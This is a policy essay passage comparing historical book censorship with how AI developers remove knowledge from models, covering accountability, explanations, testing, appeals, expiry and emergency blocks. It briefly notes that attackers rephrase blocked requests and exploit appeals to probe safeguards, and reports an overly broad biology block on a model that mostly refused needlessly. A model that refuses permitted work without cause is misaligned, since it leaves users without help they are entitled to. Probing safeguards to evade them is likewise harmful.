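The EU's code calls for developers of the most capable models to assign responsibility for serious risks to particular people or bodies within the company, but it does not require them to tell the public who approved a given removal. OpenAI requires its biology customers to name the person who oversees access, but its published terms do not name who at OpenAI decides on applications.

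Publishing an employee's name could expose her to harassment, especially if she decides what to remove about terrorism or abortion. A company can publish the name of the responsible office and keep hers in a record that a regulator can inspect. The remaining drawbacks are small, though the company may be embarrassed to discover that nobody had made the decision.

### A stated reason

The Council of Trent's list banned 610 authors outright without giving reasons. Four centuries later, Kelly Wilson's dental practice appeared on Australia's secret web blacklist. Officials confirmed the listing to her but did not explain it, so she could not contest the reason.

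The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms that remove something a user has posted to explain the decision, disclose any use of automated tools and tell the user how to challenge it. These duties concern material that users upload, so they generally do not cover a chatbot's refusal or a gap in its training. California's requirement to state the purpose of data cleaning comes closer, but it applies to whole datasets.

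Explaining why a request was blocked takes time, and a precise explanation can help an attacker rephrase the request. A user whose question about a virus is blocked needs to know that a biology filter stopped it, but not which words triggered the filter. The company should still record those words in case she complains.

### The narrowest workable scope

Doctors lost their editions of Galen under Paul IV's Index because Protestants had edited them. Within two months, the Vatican issued instructions that began to offer alternatives to a complete ban. Officials would have prevented some trouble if, before publishing the list, they had asked doctors which books they used.

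Companies have commercial reasons to keep removals narrow, since customers dislike pointless refusals. They also have a legal reason in China, where the standard for generative AI limits wrongful refusals in its test to 5 per cent. Anthropic also keeps its exceptions narrow. Approval for security work changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biological viruses.

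A narrow removal can fail because dangerous knowledge often comes from combining harmless facts. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could work out the formulas of some toxic molecules from an ordinary school chemistry course. Removing only the formulas would leave the means of deriving them, but removing school chemistry would ruin the model for millions of pupils. The developer has to choose a removal between these two, and should record the wider and narrower removals it tried.

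### Tests for return and collateral loss

Ballantine sold a cut text of *Fahrenheit 451* to ordinary readers for well over a year before students and teachers noticed. Comparing one new copy with an old one would have revealed the mistake.

Models need more elaborate tests, including the retraining tests described earlier. Yoon and colleagues recommend also running these on a model that was never trained on the disputed data, for comparison. The EU's code requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate the models' risks and the strength of their safety measures, but it does not specify a test for the loss of neighbouring subjects.

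A removal that passes every test may still fail in use. If it fails on 1 per cent of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A tester who finds none can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. On a service that receives a million such prompts, that could still mean up to 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that users write the same kinds of prompts as the tester, but attackers do not.

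Testing costs money, and for some content it is legally risky. Someone who checks whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces one. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exemption for approved testers. Without an exemption, developers have to rely on indirect evidence that they have removed the model's ability to produce these images, which is the most important removal to verify.

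### A route of appeal

When the professors of Bologna asked for exemptions in 1559, their request went to the pope's theologian, who served the authority that had banned the books. An applicant to a trusted-access programme is in much the same position. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. OpenAI tells applicants for GPT-Rosalind to follow the instructions in their decision notice or contact support. Neither company's published terms describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

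People can appeal related decisions to independent bodies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can challenge a removal through the platform's own complaints system and then take the dispute to a certified outside body. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to handle complaints from users whose posts they have taken down as illegal. In both the EU and Britain, people can complain to a data protection regulator about how a company uses their personal data.

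The people with most reason to appeal what a developer removes from a model may not be its customers. A historian whose subject was filtered out of the training data has reason to appeal, even though she never applied for anything and was never refused. An appeal body would have to accept complaints from people like her, and would need staff who could read confidential evidence about weapons. Persistent attackers would also use appeals to learn how the safeguards work. A small fee or a limit on repeated appeals would discourage some of this, but a fee would also deter the independent researchers who already have the hardest time getting access.

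### An expiry date

Copernicus's book stayed on the Roman Index until the edition of 1835, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. England's licensing law of 1662, by contrast, was temporary, and Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1695 without a vote to abolish it, because its supporters failed to win another renewal.

Removals from models seldom have an end date. The EU's code requires developers of the most capable models to review their safety framework at least once a year, but a review can leave every restriction in place. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer let Defense Access users rely on long-lived access keys, but it gives no end date for the restriction itself.

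Some removals should never expire. A company should not have to argue every year that its model shouldn't produce child abuse images. Expiry suits political subjects and dangers that may pass, such as an unpatched software flaw. It is easy to apply to a filter, which an engineer can switch off. Material left out before training doesn't return to the model on a set date, so the developer would have to reconsider its list of exclusions each time it trained a new model.

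### Urgent harms

This procedure can be too slow for an emergency. If users discover that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen, the developer should act before an appeal body meets, but should still complete the procedure afterwards.

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026 with a very broad block on biology because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the rules with advice from internal and external experts. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that biology safeguards then stopped the model from answering about 85 per cent less often. This suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary, though it does not show how many of the remaining ones were mistakes.

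A company can therefore block first, provided it takes a minute to record who ordered the block and why. It can set the block to expire in, say, 30 days unless someone has tested it, narrowed it and decided to renew it. Appeals can begin during that period. If the danger is still serious after 30 days, renewal should be easy.

This works only for a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model has to do the slow work before release, when a delay costs money but puts no one in danger.

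The greater risk with urgent measures is that they outlast the emergency. Rome began softening the Index of 1559 in less than two months, but took 48 years to print its only official list of corrections.
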